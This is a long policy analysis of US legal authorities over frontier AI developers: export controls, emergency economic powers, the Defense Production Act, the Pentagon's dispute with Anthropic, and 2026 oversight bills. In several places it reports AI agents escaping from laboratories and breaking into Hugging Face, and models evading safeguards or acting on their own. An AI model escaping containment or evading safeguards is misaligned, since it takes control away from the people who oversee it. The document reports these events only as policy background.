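The legal basis was also open to doubt. A congressional letter of June 18, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), identified it as section 744.22(b) of the export rules. That provision lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence user, but Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals whether or not they had any link to military intelligence.

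Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of these laws unprecedented because it targeted people who merely used a model. A customer who sends prompts to a data centre in Virginia never receives the model's weights. In opinions going back to 2009, Commerce had told cloud companies that providing computing power was not in itself an export.

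Anthropic chose to negotiate, and its senior technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on June 15. Late that month, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

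Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30 after a new review of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had made commitments that included looking for and fixing security risks, DW reported. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

The controls lasted 18 days and no court ruled on them, so their legality is untested. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. In a crisis, Commerce could therefore take a model away from utilities that were using it to recover, without asking CISA first.

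### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. President Obama declared one over foreign hacking in April 2015, and later presidents have renewed it. A president responding to a foreign AI-enabled attack therefore might not need a new declaration.

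The Treasury would most likely use the act to put the hackers on its sanctions list. A developer would then have to close their accounts and refuse them service. The government can also use the act to demand records of the transactions the act covers. Those records might help the Treasury learn who paid for an account, but the Stored Communications Act would probably still protect the prompts.

The president could go further and require companies to check who their foreign customers are. In January 2021, Trump used IEEPA to order such a rule for cloud companies. Three years later, Commerce proposed a rule that would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models that could be used for hacking. It does not appear to have issued a final version. A developer that only sells access to its own model might not count as a cloud company under such a rule.

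IEEPA would be of little use against an American hacker or an agent that had escaped from an American laboratory. It also bars the president from restricting personal communications or the exchange of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on these exceptions in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the Court would also scrutinise other new uses of it.

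An IEEPA emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but in practice that needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company supply something than to making it stop an activity. The government can place a "rated" order, which the company must generally accept and fill before its other work. In March 2020, Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators. After an attack on the power grid, officials could order a developer to give CISA's response teams computing capacity ahead of commercial customers.

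It is less clear whether the government could use a rated order to change the product. Commerce's rules normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that it does not supply a model without safeguards, and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. But the rules let Commerce direct a company to accept such an order anyway, and no court appears to have decided how they apply to an AI model.

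The act also lets the government demand information about an industry that national defence depends on. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. Trump revoked that order, but the statute behind it remained in place. If a developer refused to share test results, a president could issue a similar order, which is probably the most direct legal way to get them. The criminal penalty for ignoring such a demand is a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, which is modest for a large company, but a court can also order the company to comply.

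The act's main powers expire unless Congress extends them, which it has done more than 50 times. Officials would have to check that the latest extension was still in effect.

### Wartime powers over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act has the broadest language of these laws. If the president proclaims that a war or threat of war exists, he may close wire communication facilities or put a government department in charge of them, in exchange for fair compensation. Congress added this power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A separate part of the section covers radio equipment and also applies in other national emergencies.

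A president could try to use section 706 to make an internet provider cut off a data centre from which AI agents were attacking. Using it against the developer would be harder. Training a model is not communication by wire. A service that answers prompts might count, because the legal definition includes services "incidental" to transmission, but this is doubtful. A shutdown could also disconnect hospitals and the responders trying to help them. The president would have to proclaim at least a threat of war, which would be hard to justify if the attackers were criminals or had not yet been identified.

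A president might claim the constitutional power to compel a developer without a statute. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1952, after President Truman seized steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The purchasing laws let the government refuse to buy from a company. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon used them to pressure the company over the military's use of its model.

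American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, because it did not think Claude was safe for either purpose.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential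 to it in the second.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3. On the morning of March 4, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

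The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and legal challenges under each go to a different court (Mayer Brown, 2026). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in California and one in Washington.

### Two courts, two answers

The California case concerned section 3252, which Congress passed to keep saboteurs out of national security systems. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process.

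She also found that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. Pentagon rules also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had provided it instead. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic.

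Lin cancelled the designation and permanently barred agencies from carrying out the orders, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not proved it.

The case in Washington concerned the 2018 supply-chain act. Hickey (2026) writes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days after receiving notice of an exclusion to petition the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.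 Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in early June.

On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it would not perform national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had stressed that Anthropic cannot change a model already in use. Katsas's concern makes more sense for a future version, because Anthropic would train it, although the Pentagon and its contractors test each version before they use it.

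On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

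As of December 5, 2026, the full court does not appear to have announced a decision on rehearing. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was on hold while the D.C. Circuit case continued and still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it cannot make them end their other business with Anthropic.

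A designation would not have given the FBI any logs in the blackout example, but the threat of one could put pressure on a developer. In California, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A developer with large government contracts might hand over a great deal to avoid such a loss.

### Licensing in practice?

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licence for AI models, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argued that the government had created a licensing system in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI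 limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), and apparently without a formal order. A developer planning its next release could reasonably conclude that it should get the government's approval first.

Others read events the same way. The Center for American Progress called the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested in June that the Fable 5 episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

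The disclaimer is a weak answer to this argument because it does not limit export controls. A developer could give NSA the full 30 days of early access and still receive a letter from Commerce the day after release.

The statutes are a better answer, because none of them lets an agency require approval for every new model:

- Export controls apply to foreigners. A developer that could verify its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans. The export rules also generally do not cover technology that anyone can freely download, so a model whose weights were already public would be hard to control this way.
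- IEEPA requires a foreign interest and protects informational materials.
- The Defense Production Act can move a government order to the front of the queue, but it was not designed to keep products off the market.
- The supply-chain laws govern what the government and its contractors buy, so a developer with no government business has little to fear from them.
- Section 706 requires at least a threat of war and covers communications facilities.

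A court might also reject a licensing system based on a combination of these powers. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it grants powers of great economic importance. A developer could also argue that stopping it from publishing a model restricts speech in advance, although courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models.

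These limits only help a developer that is willing to go to court. The California case took more than five months to reach a final judgment, and an AI model can lose much of its lead over competitors in that time. Anthropic negotiated over the export order and OpenAI agreed to a limited release, so no judge examined either restriction.

"Licensing" therefore describes the pressure on a large American developer with foreign customers fairly well, but it describes the law poorly, because a licensing system would normally have published standards, a deadline for a decision and a way to appeal. The administration has shown that it can stop or delay a release, but it has not said what a company must do to avoid this. After a major attack, officials would use that power more readily, and a company whose model had just caused a blackout in three states would struggle to resist.

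### Who would give the order

NSA could not issue any of these orders. Commerce runs export controls and most of the Defense Production Act, the Treasury runs most sanctions, and the president must declare the emergencies. NSA could still supply the judgment another department acts on. If its director found that a model passed the classified threshold for hacking ability, Lutnick could cite that finding in his next letter. He would not need it, since he acted in June without any review by other agencies, but it would make the letter easier to defend in court, where judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

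The military and the intelligence agencies have more direct power over what the government buys. Hegseth made the supply-chain decision himself. The 2018 act also provides for broader orders, and Jay Clayton, as Director of National Intelligence, can issue them for the intelligence agencies' systems. Emil Michael, who wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic, is also building the planned system for developers to report incidents. A developer that used it would be reporting to an official whose assessment helped the Pentagon blacklist one of its competitors.

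## Would intelligence and military oversight outlast the crisis?

If an attack blacked out three states, a president could give NSA or the Pentagon new duties over AI developers within days. Whether those duties would last five years would depend on their legal basis and on what "oversight" means.

### What would count as lasting oversight

Oversight counts as lasting if an intelligence or military body has a standing power to inspect a developer's models, set conditions on them or delay their release, and keeps that power after the incident ends and a new president takes office. Anyone could check this a few years after an attack by asking whether a developer could still refuse such demands, which agency would decide, and whether the power was in place before the sitting president took office.

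Access that depends on a contract or the developer's consent does not meet the definition, because the developer can end it. Nothing in force on December 5, 2026 meets the definition. Developers may refuse to give the NSA early access, and a Pentagon supplier may give up its contract. The export controls on Anthropic's models were under the authority of the Commerce Department, which is not an intelligence or military agency, and they lasted 18 days.

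The definition leaves out informal pressure, which can work just as well for a time. A developer that earns billions from the government might grant every NSA request for a decade, but it could stop if its customers objected or a new president no longer cared.

### Four powers that outlived a crisis

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows in emergencies and never shrinks all the way back. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule disputed this in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), arguing that governments have often given up emergency powers once the danger passed. Four powers from the past 25 years give each side something:

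| Power | Began | Outcome | Who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk collection of telephone records | October 2001 | Ended in November 2015 | NSA |
| Section 702 surveillance | July 2008 | Lapsed on June 12, 2026, though collection may continue until March 17, 2027 | NSA and other intelligence agencies, with yearly court approval |
| Pipeline security directives | May 2021 | Renewed yearly | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) |
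| Emergency over foreign hacking | April 2015 | Renewed yearly | Treasury |

### Telephone records

President Bush secretly authorised the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. The records showed which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. The programme ran on the president's order alone until May 2006, when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved it under section 215 of the Patriot Act, a provision on business records with no reference to collecting everyone's call records. President Obama kept the programme when he took office.

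Officials acknowledged the NSA's bulk collection of phone records only in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a copy of a court order. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorised the collection, and Congress voted to end it in June.

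The programme therefore ran for almost 12 years before the government acknowledged it, and for less than two and a half years afterwards. NSA kept control throughout. Phone companies knew about the collection, but the court's orders forbade them to discuss it. If a president imposed similar secrecy on NSA's dealings with AI developers, the developers' knowledge would not help the public much either.

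### Section 702

Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' messages, grew out of the same secret programme. In December 2005, newspapers exposed the warrantless interception of international calls, and Congress responded by putting a version of it into law with an expiry date. It renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 vote came shortly after the midnight deadline, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*.

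Surveillance under FISA Section 702 expanded in some ways and contracted in others. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress in January that the 2024 law let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The number of foreign targets rose from about 268,600 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. But FBI searches of the collected data for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

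On April 30, 2026, Congress could agree only on a six-week extension of the section, which the House passed 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead ODNI temporarily, and Democratic support for the law collapsed (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On June 5, seven Republicans joined Democrats in blocking another extension (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The section lapsed a week later.

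Surveillance under Section 702 continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explained that court orders already in force remain valid until their own expiration dates, and lawmakers have said the surveillance court approved a year of collection in March. A company that refuses to cooperate can still face contempt of court. The surveillance court took a similar view in 2008, when a company resisted a directive issued under an earlier law that had since expired.

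On June 6 the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to find other ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary," to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Without an executive order or a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the March approval expires.

Congress had not restored Section 702 by December 4. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), supporters hoped to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill before a Democratic majority, which would probably reform the law, took office in January. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, also want to renew it before January. Senator Ron Wyden and more than 25 civil society groups oppose renewing it without major changes,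 above all a warrant requirement for searches about Americans.

Over 18 years, four presidential terms and part of a fifth did little to loosen the intelligence agencies' hold on this power. The expiry date mattered more because it gave opponents a vote every few years, and in 2026 they had enough votes to block renewal. Congress could also set an expiry date for any power over AI developers, though the nine months of collection after the lapse show that a power may outlast its expiry date.

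### Pipelines and sanctions

The pipeline record is closer to the blackout example. Before the Colonial Pipeline attack, TSA, the Homeland Security agency best known for screening airline passengers, had only voluntary security guidelines for pipelines. On May 27, 2021, less than three weeks after Colonial shut its pipeline, TSA ordered major operators to report attacks to CISA within 12 hours. A second directive in July required specific defences.

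TSA could act quickly because a 2001 law let it issue security directives without the usual public comment period. Operators complained that the July directive was too rigid, and a year later TSA rewrote it to let them choose how to reach the required results. The agency has renewed the directives under Biden and Trump. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

NSA and Cyber Command gained no power over pipeline companies after the Colonial Pipeline attack, even though officials treated it as a national security matter. TSA took on oversight because it had the legal authority to regulate pipeline security. No agency has comparable authority over AI developers, but Commerce's export controls come closest, so Commerce is better placed than NSA to oversee them.

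The emergency over foreign hacking, which lets the Treasury sanction hackers, is the easiest of the four powers to keep. A president renews it by sending Congress a short notice, as both Trump and Biden did. A president who let it lapse would have to explain why hackers no longer deserved sanctions. Presidents have kept the emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979 going for decades in the same way.

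Intelligence agencies help the Treasury decide whom to sanction, but the Treasury signs the order. In June 2025 Trump limited these sanctions to foreigners, so they would be a poor basis for supervising an American developer.

### Powers that disappeared

These four records support Higgs's claim that emergency powers last, since each power outlasted the emergency and the president that produced it. They give much less support to the idea that a crisis moves control from civilian to intelligence agencies, because NSA, TSA and the Treasury each kept the powers they had started with.

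Some powers are famous partly because they lasted. Shorter-lived powers are easy to forget, and AI policy already has some. President Biden's order that developers report on their most powerful models lasted less than 15 months, and the Cyber Safety Review Board lasted under four years. President Trump ended both on the first day of his second term.

Unlike compulsory reporting, voluntary safety testing survived a change of president. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Biden White House secured promises of safety testing from developers in 2023, and describes Trump's voluntary framework as a continuation of that approach. A future president may likewise find it easier to keep asking developers for their models than to defend an order that requires developers to provide them.

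### What would help a security agency keep its role

A new administration would find it hard to give up the secret knowledge NSA gained by working with developers, such as which foreign hackers had used which models. A president who ended that work might have to explain the decision after the next attack. Officials make a similar case for Section 702 when they tell Congress that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The law professor Michael Glennon argued in *National Security and Double Government* (2014) that career security officials keep policy much the same whoever is president.

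Money would also help intelligence oversight last. The intelligence agencies' main budget request for fiscal 2027 was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. CAISI, Commerce's testing unit, had up to $10 million in fiscal 2026. The two budgets are not directly comparable, because the larger one pays for every kind of national intelligence work. Still, NSA could assign 50 more people to testing models without much trouble, while CAISI would probably have to ask Congress first.

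The companies may want the arrangement to continue. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, warned that developers that stayed out of the voluntary framework could find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal security resources. They thought the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts coming. A developer that has already paid for cleared staff and secure rooms may also be happy for smaller competitors to face the same costs.

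Further attacks would make intelligence and military oversight more likely to outlast the crisis. If a blackout led to a temporary programme with a two-year limit, a second blackout in month 20 would make that limit very hard to enforce.

### What would work against it

NSA's role in testing rests on an executive order, which the next president can revoke. Congress could make the role permanent, but it would have to choose between NSA and Commerce, which both want the work, or keep both involved, as Senator Ted Budd favors.

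Developers can also resist in ways that phone companies seldom did. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon show that a large developer will risk losing government business to keep limits on its model, at least when officials attack the company publicly. The suits had split results, so judges may disagree about how much to defer to the military.

Public opinion is harder to predict. Voters frightened by a blackout might welcome military control of AI companies for a few months, but many of them might object once they learned that a spy agency had access to a company that stores their private chatbot conversations. The fight over Section 702 split both parties, and a bill giving the NSA power over AI services would probably do the same.

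Jack Goldsmith, who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that courts, Congress, journalists and government lawyers had restrained the president after the September 11 attacks more than critics recognised. He also argued that the changes they forced made the remaining policies more legitimate and easier for Obama to keep. Lawsuits and hearings might end an NSA programme for AI developers, or they might help it last by forcing similar changes.

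### Who checks the intelligence agencies

The House and Senate intelligence committees are the main outside check on the intelligence agencies. Congress created them in the 1970s after investigations found that NSA, the CIA and the FBI had spied on Americans. The committees can see secret programmes, write the agencies' annual authorization bill and recommend cuts to their budgets.

Agencies do not always give the intelligence committees what they ask for. In spring 2026 the Senate committee's chair, Tom Cotton, and Warner asked the administration to publish the surveillance court's March order within 15 days. The administration still had not published it by December 4. In July the House committee voted to withhold part of ODNI's funding until the office delivered overdue reports on the 2024 and 2026 elections, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local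 threat intelligence*. A committee that has to threaten to withhold funding to get a late report may also struggle to learn promptly how NSA is using an unreleased model.

Democrats will take over both committees in January 2027, which could make the committees tougher on the Trump administration. But Himes wants the intelligence agencies and Commerce involved in testing, so new leaders might add civilian checks without taking testing away from NSA.

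Inspectors general audit agencies from the inside and can investigate complaints from staff. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Their offices still operate, but an inspector who expects to be fired for a critical report may be slower to write one.

The privacy board that examined the telephone programme is in worse condition. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member, two short of a quorum. A judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. It is unclear whether the board had regained a quorum by December 5, 2026. Even a full board might lack the authority to examine NSA's model testing, because the law that created the board focuses on counterterrorism.

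Courts can be powerful once a case reaches them, but a challenge to NSA's decisions about AI models might not get that far. The surveillance court reviews the rules for Section 702, and continues to do so while existing orders remain in force, but it has no similar duty to review NSA's decisions about AI models. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to be intercepting their messages. A developer that did not know how NSA had classified its model could have the same problem, though one that received a direct order to delay a release would have a much better chance of getting into court.

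These checks are designed mainly to oversee spying, and none of them gives a developer a quick way to dispute NSA's technical judgment. Congress could at least require NSA to report its error rate to the committees.

### The 2026 bills on who would test models

Several bills would have a particular agency test models or receive information about them, but none would give NSA a general power to stop a model's release.

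| Bill | Who would gain a role | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Commerce | Put CAISI into law and continue voluntary testing | House Science Committee approved it on June 25 |
| Senate intelligence bill, S. 4615 | NSA | Share threat intelligence with developers and open a research test-bed | Committee sent it to the Senate on August 5 |
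| House intelligence bill | NSA | Put its AI Security Center into law and expand it | House Intelligence Committee approved it in July |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Pentagon | Require reports from its largest AI contractors | Senators had proposed it by October 8 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors, among others | Require audits, incident reports and risk assessments | House members introduced it on July 23 |

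The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is the clearest proposal for civilian testing. It would turn CAISI into the Center for AI Security and Innovation and let it run classified and unclassified tests under voluntary agreements. The center would have to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system" within 180 days. NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is secret, so a model could meet one agency's definition but not the other's without its developer knowing why.

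The bill would let the centre publish its evaluations, but information from developers would stay confidential unless they agreed to release it. No government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activity. The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules, and the section creating it would expire after five years. Even if Congress moved it to NSA unchanged, the centre would not meet the definition of lasting oversight.

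The civilian centre's budget is a weak point. The bill authorises $20 million a year and lets the centre hire up to 15 technical experts under a special hiring power. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the money "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chair also wanted more money. Without more money, the centre might still depend on NSA to test the most dangerous models, even with a legal mandate.

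Under the Senate intelligence bill, NSA's AI Security Center, which works on protecting AI from hackers, would run a three-year pilot to share intelligence with AI developers. It would also offer company and university researchers a test-bed for security work, including tests of models before release. Use of the test-bed would be voluntary, and the committee's report does not describe any power for NSA to demand a model.

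The same bill would limit the intelligence agencies' domestic role. It would rule out subpoena powers for the Director of National Intelligence and define intelligence as foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The senators seem to want intelligence agencies to help AI companies against foreign threats rather than police the companies.

Section 709 could still delay a release. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the president and the intelligence committees a risk analysis at least 90 days before Commerce licensed an export of AI technology. The committee's summary does not specify whether this covers models as well as chips. If it covers models, and Commerce again required a licence for foreign customers, a developer could wait three months or more. Commerce would still decide whether to grant the licence, but a late analysis could delay that decision.

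The Pentagon bill comes closest to lasting military oversight. The bill, from Senators Jim Banks (R-Ind.) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-N.Y.), would apply mainly to companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights and whether their models had evaded safeguards or acted on their own. They would also have to certify this information at least every 90 days and report any theft of weights within 72 hours.

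This would be a standing statutory duty that a military department would enforce across presidencies. It would also reveal some behaviour that CIRCIA would miss. But a company could escape the duty by giving up large Pentagon contracts, though that might not be a realistic choice for a developer that depended on them. The bill as Vincent describes it also would not let the department delay a public release.

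Obernolte and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin took another approach in the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements would vary with a developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). They drew the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Unlike the Pentagon bill, the FRONTIER Act would cover large developers without government contracts.

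The intelligence bills are better placed to pass before this Congress ends. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass by early January must start again in the new Congress. Lawmakers usually fold the intelligence bill, or parts of it, into the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. NSA's centre could therefore gain a place in law before CAISI does, even though CAISI's bill won a unanimous committee vote.

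### How the type of attack would change the outcome

The comparison below is an inference from these records and from the law as of December 5, 2026. No attack on the scale of the blackout example has tested it.

An attack by a foreign state would give NSA its best chance of a lasting role. Congress has repeatedly accepted secret surveillance when officials could point to foreign enemies, and a Chinese operation against the power grid would be a stronger case than most. The most likely results are a larger NSA centre, more classified work with developers and a new duty to report suspicious foreign accounts. Congress might also require NSA to test the most capable models before release. That could meet the definition if NSA could delay the release. But the developer would look more like a victim than a culprit, so lawmakers might see little reason to let NSA supervise its conduct.

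The Colonial Pipeline case is the better guide to what would follow a criminal attack. After criminals caused that crisis, a civilian agency wrote compulsory rules that survived a change of president. After an AI-enabled attack, Congress might require AI developers to check customers' identities and report misuse quickly to CISA or the FBI. The Treasury could add the gang to its sanctions list. NSA and Cyber Command might help find and disrupt the criminals abroad, but they would have a weak claim to oversee an American company once that work ended.

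An escaped agent would create the strongest demand for someone to inspect the developer, because the developer's own test would have caused the damage. But NSA would have the weakest claim to do the inspecting, since there would be no foreign attacker to track. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Adding them would put the response in a public law about developers' conduct.

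The White House responded differently to the 2026 escapes, working with companies on secret safety measures and, in October, choosing the Director of National Intelligence to lead its AI task force. Lawmakers criticised the secret measures as part of an "ad-hoc" strategy. A president could therefore turn to intelligence officials even when no foreign power was involved. Such an arrangement could start much sooner than a new law, but the next president could end it by signing an order. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, only Congress or the courts could remove its audits.
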